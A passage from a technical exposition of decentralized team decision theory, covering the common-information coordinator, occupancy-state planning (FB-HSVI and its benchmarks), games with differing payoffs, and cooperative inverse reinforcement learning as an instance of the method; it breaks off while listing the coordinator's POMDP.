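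Suppose each buffer is full with probability 0.4, independently of the other, and a new packet arrives at each device with probability 0.2 between steps. A packet that arrives at a full buffer is lost. Device 1 sends and device 2 doesn't. If both devices had the rule to send when full, device 2's buffer must have been empty, so it is full at the next step with probability 0.2. If device 2 had the rule to stay silent, its silence gives no information about its buffer, and that probability is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. The shared memory is the same in both cases, so the correct belief can't be worked out from it without also knowing the rule.

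With two steps to go, the coordinator has the following choices. By symmetry, it doesn't matter which device sends alone at the first step.

| Rules at the first step | Expected packets delivered at the first step | At the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send if they have a packet | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Only device 1 sends if it has a packet | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Both stay silent | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

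If both devices may send, they collide with probability 0.16. After a collision, everyone knows that both buffers are full, and the coordinator can guarantee that one packet gets through by letting only one device send. Without a collision, each buffer is full with probability only 0.2 at the second step, and the best pair of rules delivers 0.32 packets on average. If only device 1 may send at first, device 2 should have the second step to itself. With a single step left, the coordinator would let both send, because this delivers 0.48 packets on average, compared with 0.40 if only one may send. With two steps left, taking turns is slightly better.

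### Why the optimal cost is the same

Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

Start with a joint policy in which member $i$ takes the action $g_t^i(Y_t^i, M_t^i, C_t)$. For any given contents of the shared memory, this leaves a function of the member's private information. Let the coordinator issue exactly that function of the observation $y$ and the local memory $m$:

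$$d_t(C_t) = \gamma_t, \quad \text{where} \quad \gamma_t^i(y, m) = g_t^i(y, m, C_t).$$

If the original team and the coordinated one start in the same state and face the same noise, their members make the same first observations and so take the same first actions. The next state and all the memories are then the same too, so the next actions are also the same, and this continues to the last step. The costs are therefore equal for every initial state and noise sequence, and so they are equal on average.

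The other direction starts with a plan $d$ for the coordinator, whose rules at time $t$ may depend on the shared memory and on the rules issued earlier. Members of the original team never receive these rules, but they can reconstruct them because the shared memory at time $t$ still contains everything it contained before. They compute $\gamma_1 = d_1(C_1)$, then $\gamma_2 = d_2(C_2, \gamma_1)$, and so on up to $\gamma_t$. If each member applies their own part of $\gamma_t$ to their private information, the same step-by-step comparison shows that the costs agree.

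The second construction turns any coordinator's plan into a joint policy with the same cost, so no plan can have a lower cost than every joint policy. The first construction likewise rules out a joint policy with a lower cost than every plan. The two problems therefore have the same optimal cost, and one can solve the coordinator's problem and translate the solution back into a joint policy.

### Doing without a coordinator

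The team needs no actual coordinator and no extra messages. Nayyar and colleagues write that they invented the coordinator "purely for conceptual clarity", and that each member can solve the coordinator's problem alone. Nayyar and Teneketzis describe a member using the common observations to work out which rule the coordinator would have chosen, then applying that rule to their private observation.

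In the channel example, suppose the devices take turns. At the second step, device 1 knows whether its own buffer is full, but device 2 doesn't. From what they both know, each can compute that the probability of a full buffer is 0.2 for device 1 and 0.52 for device 2. Both conclude that device 2 should send if it can and that device 1 should stay silent. Even if device 1 has just received a packet, it has to use the 0.2 to work out the rules, because device 2 can't know about the new packet.

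This overcomes the two difficulties that made a team harder to plan for than a single agent. Members with different information hold different beliefs about the state, but they all compute the same common-information belief. And although they can't predict each other's actions, they know which function each of the others is applying. They also have to agree beforehand how to break ties, because two sets of rules may be equally good while a mixture of them is bad, as in the example where the first member either copies $\omega$ or does the opposite. A person in such a team would have to carry out the same calculations, or at least act as if they had.

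Mahajan and Mannan's argument is roughly that a single dynamic program for the whole team must have a state that all the members know, because every member must be able to use the program. If the members chose their actions from that state alone, they would waste their private information. Each step of the program must therefore choose functions from private information to actions, rather than the actions themselves.

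### What the members need to remember

The equivalence also shows what form an optimal policy can take. There is always an optimal joint policy in which each member's action depends only on their private information and the current belief:

$$U_t^i = g_t^i(Y_t^i, M_t^i, \pi_t).$$

The shared memory grows at every step, but the members can replace it with a probability distribution, called a belief. They can also leave the current observations out of the belief, because the probabilities of those observations follow from the state and the known noise.

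The person-by-person method, which fixes everyone else's policy and looks for one member's best reply, can't establish this result. If the others' actions depend on details of the shared memory that the belief leaves out, a member may need the same details to predict those actions. A member can safely ignore the details only if everyone else does too. The method is still useful as a first step. In the channel problem, it shows that a device needs to remember only whether its buffer is full now, not whether it was full earlier.

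The simplification is greatest when one member has no private information. Nayyar and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network that has to find a phone when a call comes in. The phone moves at random among the network's cells, and the operator searches them one by one, at a cost for each cell. To shorten the search, the phone can report its position from time to time, also at a cost. The operator has no information that the phone lacks, so the coordinator gives the operator a search order. The phone gets a rule listing the cells from which to report. The coordinator's belief is a distribution over the phone's position, and it changes even when the phone doesn't report. If the rule was to report from cells 3 and 4 and no report arrives, the coordinator can infer that the phone was in neither.

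The coordinator's method reduces to older ones at the extremes. If all members have the same information, there is no private information for a rule to depend on, so the coordinator chooses actions directly and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. If the members share nothing, the coordinator observes nothing and has to plan everything from the model, as the designer does. Between these extremes, the coordinator's task at each step is smaller than the designer's, because the designer must choose functions of the shared memory as well as of the private information.

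### Delayed sharing

The method also settled an old question about the form of optimal policies in teams whose members share everything after a delay of $k$ steps. In 1971 Witsenhausen asserted that the members could, in effect, replace the whole shared record with a probability distribution over the state at the point where the record stops, and still act optimally. In 1978 Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand showed that this is true for a delay of one step but false for longer delays. Their counterexample has two members, three time steps and a delay of two. The correct form remained an open problem until Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published a solution in 2011.

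The common-information belief makes it clear why a delay of one step is special. At time $t$, the members then share all observations and actions up to time $t-1$, and the only private information is each member's current observation. The belief reduces to

$$\Pr(X_t \mid Y_{1:t-1}, U_{1:t-1}),$$

where $Y_{1:t-1}$ and $U_{1:t-1}$ stand for everyone's observations and actions up to time $t-1$. Since all the actions are known, the rules that produced them don't matter. This is the distribution that Witsenhausen had in mind.

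With a delay of two steps, the members' most recent past observations and actions are also private. The coordinator needs a belief about the state together with these,

$$\Pr(X_t, Y_{t-1}, U_{t-1} \mid Y_{1:t-2}, U_{1:t-2}, \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_{t-1}),$$

and this depends on the rules by which the members turned their last observations into actions. A distribution over the older state doesn't contain those rules. Two different shared records can lead to the same distribution over the older state even though the members acted on different rules afterwards, because each of them knew only a part of the record at the time. The solution is to keep the larger belief. For a delay of $k$ steps, it covers the current state and everything that members have seen and done in the last $k-1$ steps but not yet shared. Nayyar and colleagues note that this is simpler than the form in their own 2011 paper.

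Longer delays are still an obstacle for some other methods. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) notes that researchers have applied the theory of static teams to one-step delays, but calls extending this to arbitrary delays a challenge, particularly because of Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample.

Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, proposes a different dynamic program and illustrates it with the same counterexample. Malikopoulos takes the viewpoint of a "manager" who plans centrally, and reports a state for the team's problem that doesn't depend on the members' strategies. Each step then minimises over actions instead of functions, which would remove the main computational burden of the coordinator's method. Malikopoulos also reports that each member can arrive at the manager's solution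 by solving their own dynamic program. Minimising over actions is hard to reconcile with Mahajan and Mannan's argument that each step must choose functions. A state that doesn't depend on strategies also has to account for cases like the two-person example in which the second member sees only $U_1$. There, the probability that $\omega$ is 0 after $U_1 = 0$ is 1 if the first member copies $\omega$ and 0 if the first member does the opposite.

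### What the method assumes

The shared memory must never lose anything. If the members forgot part of it, they could no longer reconstruct the earlier rules, and the formula for updating the belief would fail. An ordinary POMDP makes the same assumption about its single agent, who remembers all past observations or at least a belief computed from them.

The protocol for local memories must not depend on the contents of the shared memory. If a member kept an observation only when the shared memory contained a certain message, the current hidden state and the rules would no longer determine what the member remembers next. Including the shared memory in the hidden state would fix this, but the hidden state would then grow at every step.

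All members must also know the same model, including the initial distribution, the noise, the costs and the protocol. The coordinator's plan depends on this model, and a member with a different one would generally compute a different belief from the same shared memory. That member might then apply a rule that doesn't fit the others' rules, and the shared memory wouldn't immediately reveal the mistake.

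Nayyar and colleagues assume that states, observations and actions take finitely many values. Nayyar and Teneketzis point out that infinitely many values may require further technical conditions to make sure that the coordinator's strategies are well defined. An infinite horizon is easier to handle. If future costs are discounted, and the model and the sets of possible private information stay the same over time, some optimal policy uses the same function of private information and belief at every step. A member can still respond differently to the same private information at different steps, because the belief changes. This is true even in a team that shares nothing, where the belief follows a path known in advance.

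### Common knowledge without a shared memory

Some teams have no growing shared memory, and yet their members have knowledge in common. Nayyar and Teneketzis extended the method to these teams in 2019. They use Witsenhausen's intrinsic model, with one member for each decision. The common knowledge at step $t$ is everything that member $t$ and all later members know, including what they can deduce. If $J_s$ stands for the information of member $s$ and there are $T$ members, it is

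$$\mathcal{C}_t = J_t \cap J_{t+1} \cap \dots \cap J_T.$$

Common knowledge defined in this way never shrinks, because fewer members remain as $t$ increases and a fact only has to be known to those who remain. The coordinator therefore never forgets anything, even if individual members don't know what earlier ones knew.

Their example has three members and an uncertain input $\omega$, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

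- Member 1 learns whether $\omega$ is in $\{1,2\}$, in $\{3,4\}$ or equal to 5.
- Member 2 learns whether it is in $\{1,3\}$, in $\{2,4\}$ or equal to 5.
- Member 3 learns what member 1 learned, and also whether $\omega$ is in $\{1,4\}$, in $\{2,5\}$ or equal to 3.

All three members know whether $\omega$ is 5, even though no observation is available to all three, or even to both member 2 and member 3. A coordinator who looked only for shared observations would therefore see nothing and be no better off than the designer. Member 3 can work out $\omega$ exactly, and so knows everything member 2 knows.

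Before member 1 acts, the coordinator knows whether $\omega$ is 5. If it is, the coordinator can name an action; otherwise it needs a rule with one action for $\{1,2\}$ and one for $\{3,4\}$. Before member 2 acts, the coordinator knows everything member 2 knows, so it can again name an action. Before member 3 acts, it knows $\omega$. If each member has two possible actions, there are $8 \times 8 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ joint policies, but the coordinator can find the best one with 66 evaluations (40 for the last member, 20 for the second and 6 for the first).

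### When the belief doesn't depend on past rules

The belief in the coordinator's problem is sometimes said to be independent of strategy. Nayyar and Teneketzis mean that the past rules affect the belief, but once those rules are given, the plan the coordinator used to choose them does not. This holds in every team they consider, because the coordinator remembers all the common knowledge and all the rules.

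A much stronger condition requires the belief to be the same under any rules the members could have followed to produce the same common information. One-step delayed sharing satisfies it. The two devices on the channel don't, since the probability that device 2 has a packet was either 0.2 or 0.52, depending on the rules. The kitchen doesn't either, because what the robot should infer when the human takes bread depends on the human's rule.

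*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) relies on the stronger condition. It studies teams that steer a linear system with normally distributed noise and quadratic costs. The members choose both how to act and what to tell each other, and communication may also have a cost. The paper first fixes the communication plan and looks for the best way to act. It assumes that the information structure is partially nested, that every action that affects the system shows up in someone else's next observation, and that members leave actions with no effect out of their records.

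Even in these teams, the belief can depend on past rules. A member may know everything an earlier member knew without having seen that member's action, and must then work out the action from the earlier member's rule. You and Zhang therefore add such actions to the members' information. This doesn't lower the optimal cost, since anyone who knows the earlier member's information and rule could already compute the action. Once the action is included, nobody needs the rule to update the belief, and You and Zhang prove that the expanded problem satisfies the stronger condition.

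The belief is then a normal distribution. Its covariance does not depend on what the members do, so they can calculate it in advance, and its mean is a fixed linear function of the common information. The coordinator only has to track the mean, which is a finite list of numbers, while the general method would have to track a distribution over continuous quantities. The best rules are linear in this mean and in the member's private information, so you and Zhang can compute them by solving a sequence of matrix equations, called Riccati equations, instead of searching through functions.

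## Occupancy states: planning when nothing is shared

If the members of a team share nothing during play, as is usual in a Dec-POMDP, the coordinator has nothing to observe and must plan every decision rule in advance. Dibangoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that the coordinator's problem is then an MDP without randomness, whose states are probability distributions. The conversion is exact, and the MDP's value function has the same shape as a POMDP's, so algorithms for POMDPs can search for the best joint policy. Dibangoye and colleagues developed the method further in a longer 2016 paper with the same title.

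### The planner's state

Let $h$ be the joint history, a list of everything each agent has done and observed so far. A joint decision rule $\gamma$ consists of one decision rule per agent, and $\gamma(h)$ lists the actions the agents take when each applies its own rule to its own part of $h$. The occupancy state at time $t$ is the probability distribution over the hidden state and the joint history, given the initial distribution $b_0$ and the rules chosen so far:

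$$\xi_t(s,h) = \Pr(s_t = s,\ h_t = h \mid b_0, \gamma_0, \dots, \gamma_{t-1}).$$

It is a forecast that the planner makes before play begins. With $T$, $O$ and $R$ as in a POMDP, but for joint actions and joint observations, the occupancy state changes by

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s', (h,a,o)\big) = \mathbf{1}\{\gamma_t(h) = a\}\; O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,\xi_t(s,h),$$

where $(h,a,o)$ is the history $h$ extended by the joint action $a$ and the joint observation $o$. Unlike Bayes' rule, this formula has no denominator. The planner never learns which observations the agents received, so it keeps all of them, each with its probability. The expected reward at time $t$ is

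$$\rho(\xi_t,\gamma_t) = \sum_{s,h} \xi_t(s,h)\,R\big(s,\gamma_t(h)\big).$$

For a fixed joint rule, both formulas multiply the entries of $\xi_t$ by constants and add up the results, so both are linear in the occupancy state. Write $F_\gamma\,\xi$ for the occupancy state that follows $\xi$ under the rule $\gamma$. The dynamic program for $H$ steps is

$$V_H(\xi) = 0, \qquad V_t(\xi) = \max_{\gamma}\big[\rho(\xi,\gamma) + V_{t+1}(F_\gamma\,\xi)\big].$$

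The best joint policy is the sequence of maximising rules starting from $\xi_0 = b_0$. As in the designer's recursion, earlier rules matter only through the current state, here the occupancy state. Older exact search methods for Dec-POMDPs kept the whole list of past rules instead. If two lists lead to the same occupancy state, the same continuation is best for both, so the planner has to find it only once. The occupancy state is also smaller than the state of Witsenhausen's designer because it leaves out past hidden states and disturbances.

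### One step of the two-agent tiger problem

In the two-agent version of the tiger problem, both agents stand before the same two doors and cannot communicate. At each step, both agents choose whether to listen or open a door. Both receive the reward in the table.

| | Partner listens | Partner opens the prize door | Partner opens the tiger's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listen** | −2 | 9 | −101 |
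| **Open the prize door** | 9 | 20 | −100 |
| **Open the tiger's door** | −101 | −100 | −50 |

If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the next observations carry no information.

Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and both agents listen. The probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents hear it on the left is $0.5 \times 0.85^2 = 0.36125$. This is one of the eight entries in the occupancy state.

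| Agent 1 hears | Agent 2 hears | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| left | right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| right | left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| right | right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

Now let each agent open the door on the side away from the growl. Both find the prize with probability 0.7225, they open different doors with probability 0.255, and both meet the tiger with probability 0.0225. The expected reward of this pair of rules is

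$$20 \times 0.7225 - 100 \times 0.255 - 50 \times 0.0225 = -12.175.$$

If both listen again, the reward is $-2$, and no pair of rules does better at this step. The optimal value of the two-step problem is therefore $-4$.

With three steps, it pays to listen twice. An agent that has heard the tiger twice on the same side then opens the other door, and one that has heard it once on each side listens again. The expected reward at the last step is 9.19, for a total of 5.19. This agrees with the optimal value of 5.1908 in the 2016 paper. (The 2013 paper prints 5.2908, probably a misprint.)

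### Why the value is piecewise linear and convex

The proof works backwards from the last step. $V_H$ is zero everywhere and therefore linear. Suppose that $V_{t+1}(\xi)$ is the largest of finitely many weighted sums $\sum_{s,h}\xi(s,h)\,\beta(s,h)$, one for each vector $\beta$ in some finite set. Fix a joint rule $\gamma$ for time $t$ and one of these vectors. The expected reward now plus the value of continuing according to $\beta$ is again a weighted sum of the entries of $\xi$, with weights

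$$\alpha(s,h) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s',o} T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,\beta\big(s',(h,a,o)\big), \qquad a = \gamma(h).$$

Each $\alpha$ belongs to a complete plan for the rest of the problem, and $\alpha(s,h)$ is the plan's expected total reward if the hidden state is $s$ and the agents' histories are $h$. The rules and the vectors $\beta$ are finite in number, so the vectors $\alpha$ are too. $V_t(\xi)$ is the maximum of the corresponding weighted sums, so it is piecewise linear and convex, as in a POMDP.

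To see this shape in the tiger problem, let $p$ be the initial probability that the tiger is on the left. After both agents have listened, every entry of the occupancy state is linear in $p$. With one step left, the best pairs of rules for $p \ge 0.5$ are

- both listen, worth $-2$, up to $p = 0.58$,
- both open the right door if they heard the tiger on the left and otherwise listen, worth $45.025p - 28.325$, from $0.58$ to $0.87$,
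- both open the right door whatever they heard, worth $70p - 50$, above $0.87$.

The other side is a mirror image, so five straight pieces make up the whole function, although there are 81 pairs of rules.

Convexity means that a mixture of two occupancy states is worth no more than the average of their separate values, since the planner must use the same rules for both parts of the mixture. An algorithm can therefore bound values it has not computed. A plan found at one occupancy state gives a lower bound on the value at every other, and the values at two occupancy states give an upper bound for every mixture of them.

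The planner cannot, however, choose the best action for each joint history separately, as it could for a single agent in a POMDP. Agent 1 must do the same thing in the first two rows of the occupancy table, because it heard "left" in both and does not know what agent 2 heard. If the agents could share what they heard before acting, they would open the right door when both heard "left", open the left door when both heard "right", and listen when they heard different things. This would be worth about 12.8 instead of $-2$. Requiring each agent to act only on its own history leaves the value function convex but makes it hard to maximise over joint rules.

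### What the occupancy state is and is not

The occupancy state is the common-information belief of a coordinator who has no common information. If the shared memory is always empty and each member remembers all their own observations and actions, the private information in that belief is the joint history, and only the past rules remain to condition on. In the coordinator's update, nothing is added to the shared memory, so no hidden state is struck out and the denominator is 1. What remains is the update of the occupancy state. (Observations in a Dec-POMDP may also depend on the last action, which the coordinator's model can accommodate by making that action part of the state.)

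If the agents do have some public observations, the occupancy state can still be defined by including the public history in the distribution, as Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) do in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*. It then contains one common-information belief for every possible public history, weighted by that history's probability. The coordinator observes which history occurs and continues with a single belief, while the occupancy-state planner plans for all of them in advance.

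A single agent updates its belief during play and acts on it. The planner uses the occupancy state before play to find the agents' rules. Each agent then applies its own rules to its own history, so it never observes the occupancy state and doesn't need it during play. The occupancy state also contains the beliefs the agents will hold. An agent that heard "left" in the tiger problem should believe with probability $(0.36125 + 0.06375)/0.5 = 0.85$ that the tiger is on the left, and with probability $(0.36125 + 0.01125)/0.5 = 0.745$ that its partner heard "left" too. Both numbers come from the same table, so the planner doesn't have to track the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

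An occupancy state can also be much larger than a belief, which always has one entry per hidden state. An occupancy state needs entries for every joint history that can occur. If both agents in the tiger problem only listen, it has eight entries after one step and more than two million after ten. The planner must also know the transition and observation probabilities to compute it, so Garrido-Merchán classes the reduction as a planning tool that becomes a learning tool only under further assumptions.

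An occupancy state is different from the state-action occupancy measure used in reinforcement learning. That measure is how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state over a whole run, usually with less weight on later steps. An occupancy state describes a single time step and includes the agents' histories but not the next action.

Frans Oliehoek arrived at a closely related summary at the same time, in a 2013 paper on "plan-time sufficient statistics". His summary is a distribution over the hidden state and the agents' observations, without their past actions. A Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy made of deterministic rules, and anyone who knows those rules can reconstruct the actions from the observations. Oliehoek's version is therefore smaller and still sufficient. Dibangoye and colleagues point out that he did not show that the value function is piecewise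 linear and convex, which is the property their algorithm uses.

### Searching between two bounds

Their algorithm, feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), adapts a method that Trey Smith and Reid Simmons developed for POMDPs. FB-HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. The lower bound is a set of vectors and starts at the value the team would get if it received the worst possible reward at every remaining step. The upper bound is a set of occupancy states, each with a value, and starts at the value the team could get if everyone saw the hidden state.

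In each round, FB-HSVI starts from the initial distribution and picks the joint rule with the highest upper bound. It computes the next occupancy state and repeats this until the two bounds meet or the upper bound rules out improving on the best policy found so far. It also updates the bounds at the occupancy states it visits. Each rule leads to exactly one next state, so FB-HSVI doesn't have to choose which observation to follow at each step, as a POMDP algorithm does. It finds an optimal joint policy after finitely many rounds. If it stops early, its current policy falls short of the optimum by at most the gap between the bounds at the initial state.

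Most of the speed comes from merging histories. Two histories of an agent are equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities for the hidden state and the other agents' histories. After two rounds of listening, an agent that heard "left, right" has the same probabilities as one that heard "right, left", so the same action can serve for both. Each agent then has three classes of histories instead of four, and the number of pairs of rules falls from 6,561 to 729. The saving is larger if one agent opens a door while the other listens. The tiger then moves, the new observations carry no information, and the occupancy state shrinks from eight entries to two.

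Checking this equivalence is slow, so by default FB-HSVI merges histories only if they also end in the same few actions and observations. It uses the shortest ending that loses no information at the current occupancy state. This merges fewer histories at each occupancy state, but the classes are easier to match between occupancy states, so the bounds carry over better. In the recycling-robots benchmark, six classes of joint histories are enough at every horizon.

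The algorithm also avoids listing all joint rules where it can. In the 2013 experiments, Dibangoye and colleagues selected the rules with a constraint optimisation solver, which cut the time for three steps of the box-pushing benchmark from 2,026 seconds to 0.64. Merging histories made little difference at three steps, but at eight it cut the time from 752 seconds to 95.

The table gives the longest horizons in the 2016 experiments for five standard two-agent problems. The broadcast channel problem is a version of the problem of two devices sharing one channel. The last column covers the four older exact solvers in the comparison.

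| Problem | Hidden states | Steps solved by FB-HSVI | Value | Seconds | Steps solved by older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 10 | 15.18 | 66 | 5 |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 100 | 90.76 | 473 | not reported |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 100 | 308.78 | 3 | 5 |
| Box-pushing | 100 | 10 | 223.74 | 294 | 4 |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 10 | 26.31 | 63 | 4 |

The older methods ran on different machines, but that cannot explain such large differences in speed. At five steps of the tiger problem, the best older method needed 347 seconds and FB-HSVI needed 10. Occupancy states would not have been enough without merging histories. A version of the algorithm that kept every history never got beyond four steps, and it took 697 seconds to plan four steps of the recycling robots problem, while FB-HSVI took 0.3. The long horizons therefore depend on structure in the problems. In the recycling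 problem, each robot's latest observation already summarises its whole past, and Dibangoye and colleagues expect little benefit in problems without such structure.

The tiger problem is easy to extend for a similar reason. To the planner, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side at every step, whatever the agents have done. The team can therefore ignore the past and start a new plan at any step. The ten-step value of 15.18 is the sum of two three-step values of 5.19 and one four-step value of 4.80.

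### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

Maximising over joint rules remains a bottleneck. After two rounds of listening, each agent in the tiger problem has four possible histories and three actions, which gives 81 rules per agent and 6,561 joint rules if the planner doesn't merge any histories.

Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, avoid comparing whole pairs by letting the planner choose the agents' rules one after another. The agents still act at the same moment and see no more than before. The planner picks agent 1's rule, adds the resulting action to the occupancy state, and then picks agent 2's rule. This loses nothing, because

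$$\max_{(\gamma^1,\gamma^2)} Q(\xi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2) = \max_{\gamma^1}\max_{\gamma^2} Q(\xi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward of the current step plus the value of what follows. A problem with $n$ agents and $H$ steps turns into one with $nH$ decisions for the planner.

Each decision is easier because, once the other agent's rule and the continuation are fixed, the planner can choose an action for each of the remaining agent's histories separately. Take the tiger problem after one round of listening, with one step left, and suppose agent 1 will open the door away from the growl. If agent 2 has heard "left", its three actions contribute the following amounts to the team's expected reward:

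- $-3.75$ for listening,
- about $-6.09$ for opening the right door,
- about $-39.16$ for opening the left door.

Agent 2 should therefore listen, and by symmetry also after hearing "right", for a total of $-7.5$. The planner has compared three actions for each of two histories instead of nine rules. If agent 1 listens, the best reply is to listen too, which is worth $-2$, so the planner prefers that agent 1 listen. Unlike the person-by-person method, this method values each of agent 1's rules by the best reply to it, so it cannot get stuck at a bad pair of rules.

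For a stored set of vectors, the time to update the value at one occupancy state is now polynomial in the number of vectors and the size of the occupancy state, whereas updating for all agents at once takes time doubly exponential in the horizon in the worst case. The polynomial update doesn't contradict the proof that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, because the occupancy state can still grow exponentially and an exact value function may need a separate vector for each of the many rules that the next agent could follow.

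Peralez and colleagues tested the idea with oSARSA, an algorithm that keeps only one vector per decision. It sometimes accepts a worse policy to escape a local optimum, and it is guaranteed to come close to the best policy only in the long run. They ran one version that chooses rules one agent at a time and another that chooses them all at once, for up to an hour per run. The table shows the best of three runs on two-agent problems, alongside results for FB-HSVI.

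| Problem | Steps | One agent at a time | All at once | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 100 | 94.35 | out of time | 94.24 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 255.18 | out of time | 249.92 |
| Box-pushing | 40 | 941.07 | 918.62 | 636.28 |
| Box-pushing | 100 | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | not available |

Even at ten steps, the sequential version finds a slightly better policy for box-pushing than FB-HSVI, with a value of 224.26. The 2013 paper reported 220.45 and the 2016 paper 223.74, both supposedly within 0.01 of the optimum. Unless the benchmark changed in between, neither value was that close.

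The advantage is greater for larger teams. With seven recycling robots, the version that chooses all rules at once ran out of time even when planning only two steps, while the sequential version reached a value of 185.50 over ten steps. Two common methods in which the agents learn separately reached 85.07 and 91.07.

These values are not always optimal either. For a tiger problem with five agents, the sequential version has reported values of 3.84 over four steps but $-5.43$ over eight. If the tiger moves to a random side after a door opens, as it does in the two-agent problem, the team could play the four-step plan twice and score 7.68.

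### When the players' payoffs differ

The occupancy state describes how the hidden state and the histories evolve under given rules. This evolution doesn't depend on who receives which payoff, so the occupancy state is defined and updated the same way in games where the players have different interests. These games differ in how the players choose their rules, in the shape of the value function, and in what a player can do with the planner's solution.

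In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Escudie and colleagues describe a recursion over occupancy states for these games. It replaces the maximum with the value of an equilibrium between the two players' rules. The rules must now allow randomising, since a predictable player can be easy to beat.

The value is no longer convex in general. Suppose player 2 wins by guessing which side of a hidden coin is up. Player 1 then does worst when the side is certain and best when the odds are even, so player 1's value is highest in the middle, not at the ends. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) proves that the value is a maximum of concave functions. Each function gives the value of one of player 1's plans when player 2 picks the most damaging reply after each private history, and player 1 chooses the plan with the highest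 value. The paper's algorithm also chooses the two players' rules one after another inside the planner's calculation. This replaces one large optimisation at each step with two linear programs, which standard software solves efficiently.

Members of a team follow the common plan because they all want it to succeed, but an opponent in a zero-sum game is free to depart from it. A player who doesn't know the opponent's past rules can't compute the occupancy state, and a rule that does well against an opponent who follows the plan may lose badly to one who doesn't. Escudie and colleagues therefore use the occupancy state only to compute values. They use a second summary, the private occupancy family, to find strategies that are safe against any opponent.

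In a leader-follower game, the leader commits to a policy, and the follower then chooses the reply that maximizes their own payoff. A single occupancy state is no longer enough for a planner acting for the leader, because the follower's best reply depends on the leader's entire policy, including rules the planner hasn't chosen yet. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) replaces the occupancy state with a set of occupancy states, one for each way the follower could have played so far. The current set and the leader's next rule determine the next set, so the problem is again a deterministic MDP with the same optimal value for the leader.

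The planner can calculate the leader's payoff only when the policy is complete. It then chooses the occupancy state in the final set that is best for the follower, breaking ties in the leader's favor. Ordinary backward induction can miss good commitments. In the centipede game, for example, two players take turns either to continue or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. With backward induction, the game ends at once, with payoffs of 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower. They could have had 2 and 4 if the leader had committed to continue.

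The value function in these games is continuous, so what the planner learns about one set of occupancy states helps it evaluate similar sets, and the algorithm can guarantee a result close to the optimum. The sets can grow very quickly, because every rule open to the follower may add new occupancy states. If the players' future actions depend only on the current state of the game, the planner can discard an occupancy state when another gives the same probabilities for the current state and has already brought both players at least as much reward, and one of them more. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for leaders who never randomise and look only at the current state.

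## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an instance

In an assistance game, the human has one piece of private information, which never changes, and the robot has none. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined these games as CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and used the method of Nayyar and colleagues to convert them into POMDPs. In the resulting POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state stays the same size however long the game lasts.

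The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently and ignores the observer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that acting this way is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches never shows it where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would also try to get coffee for itself. In a CIRL game, the robot aims from the start to maximize the human's reward, which it has to learn.

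### The game and its information

A CIRL game consists of

- a set $S$ of world states,
- a set $A^H$ of human actions and a set $A^R$ of robot actions,
- the probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ after these actions,
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters,
- the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$,
- the distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ of the initial world state and the reward parameter,
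- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

Chance draws $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$ and reveals $\theta$ only to the human. At each time step, both members see the world state, choose their actions simultaneously and then see each other's action. Their shared payoff is the expected discounted sum of rewards. The conversion to a POMDP assumes that the robot doesn't see the rewards during play, because they could reveal $\theta$.

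The game has everything the coordinator's method needs.

| Requirement | In a CIRL game |
|---|---|
| Common information that never shrinks | All world states so far and both members' past actions |
| Private information that follows a fixed protocol | $\theta$ for the human, nothing for the robot |
| A hidden state that covers all private information | The pair $(s, \theta)$ |
| One model that every member knows | $T$, $R$, $P_0$ and $\gamma$ |

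The last requirement puzzled one of the paper's reviewers at the machine learning conference NIPS, which published the reviews (NIPS, 2016). The reviewer found it strange that the human should know a probability distribution over $\theta$ as well as $\theta$ itself, and suggested reading $P_0$ as the robot's prior belief. That reading is natural, but the human still has to know the distribution to work out what the robot believes, and so to compute the rules that the coordinator would choose.

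### The coordinator's POMDP

The coordinator sees everything except $\theta$. Its POMDP has the following parts:

- The hidden state is $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states.
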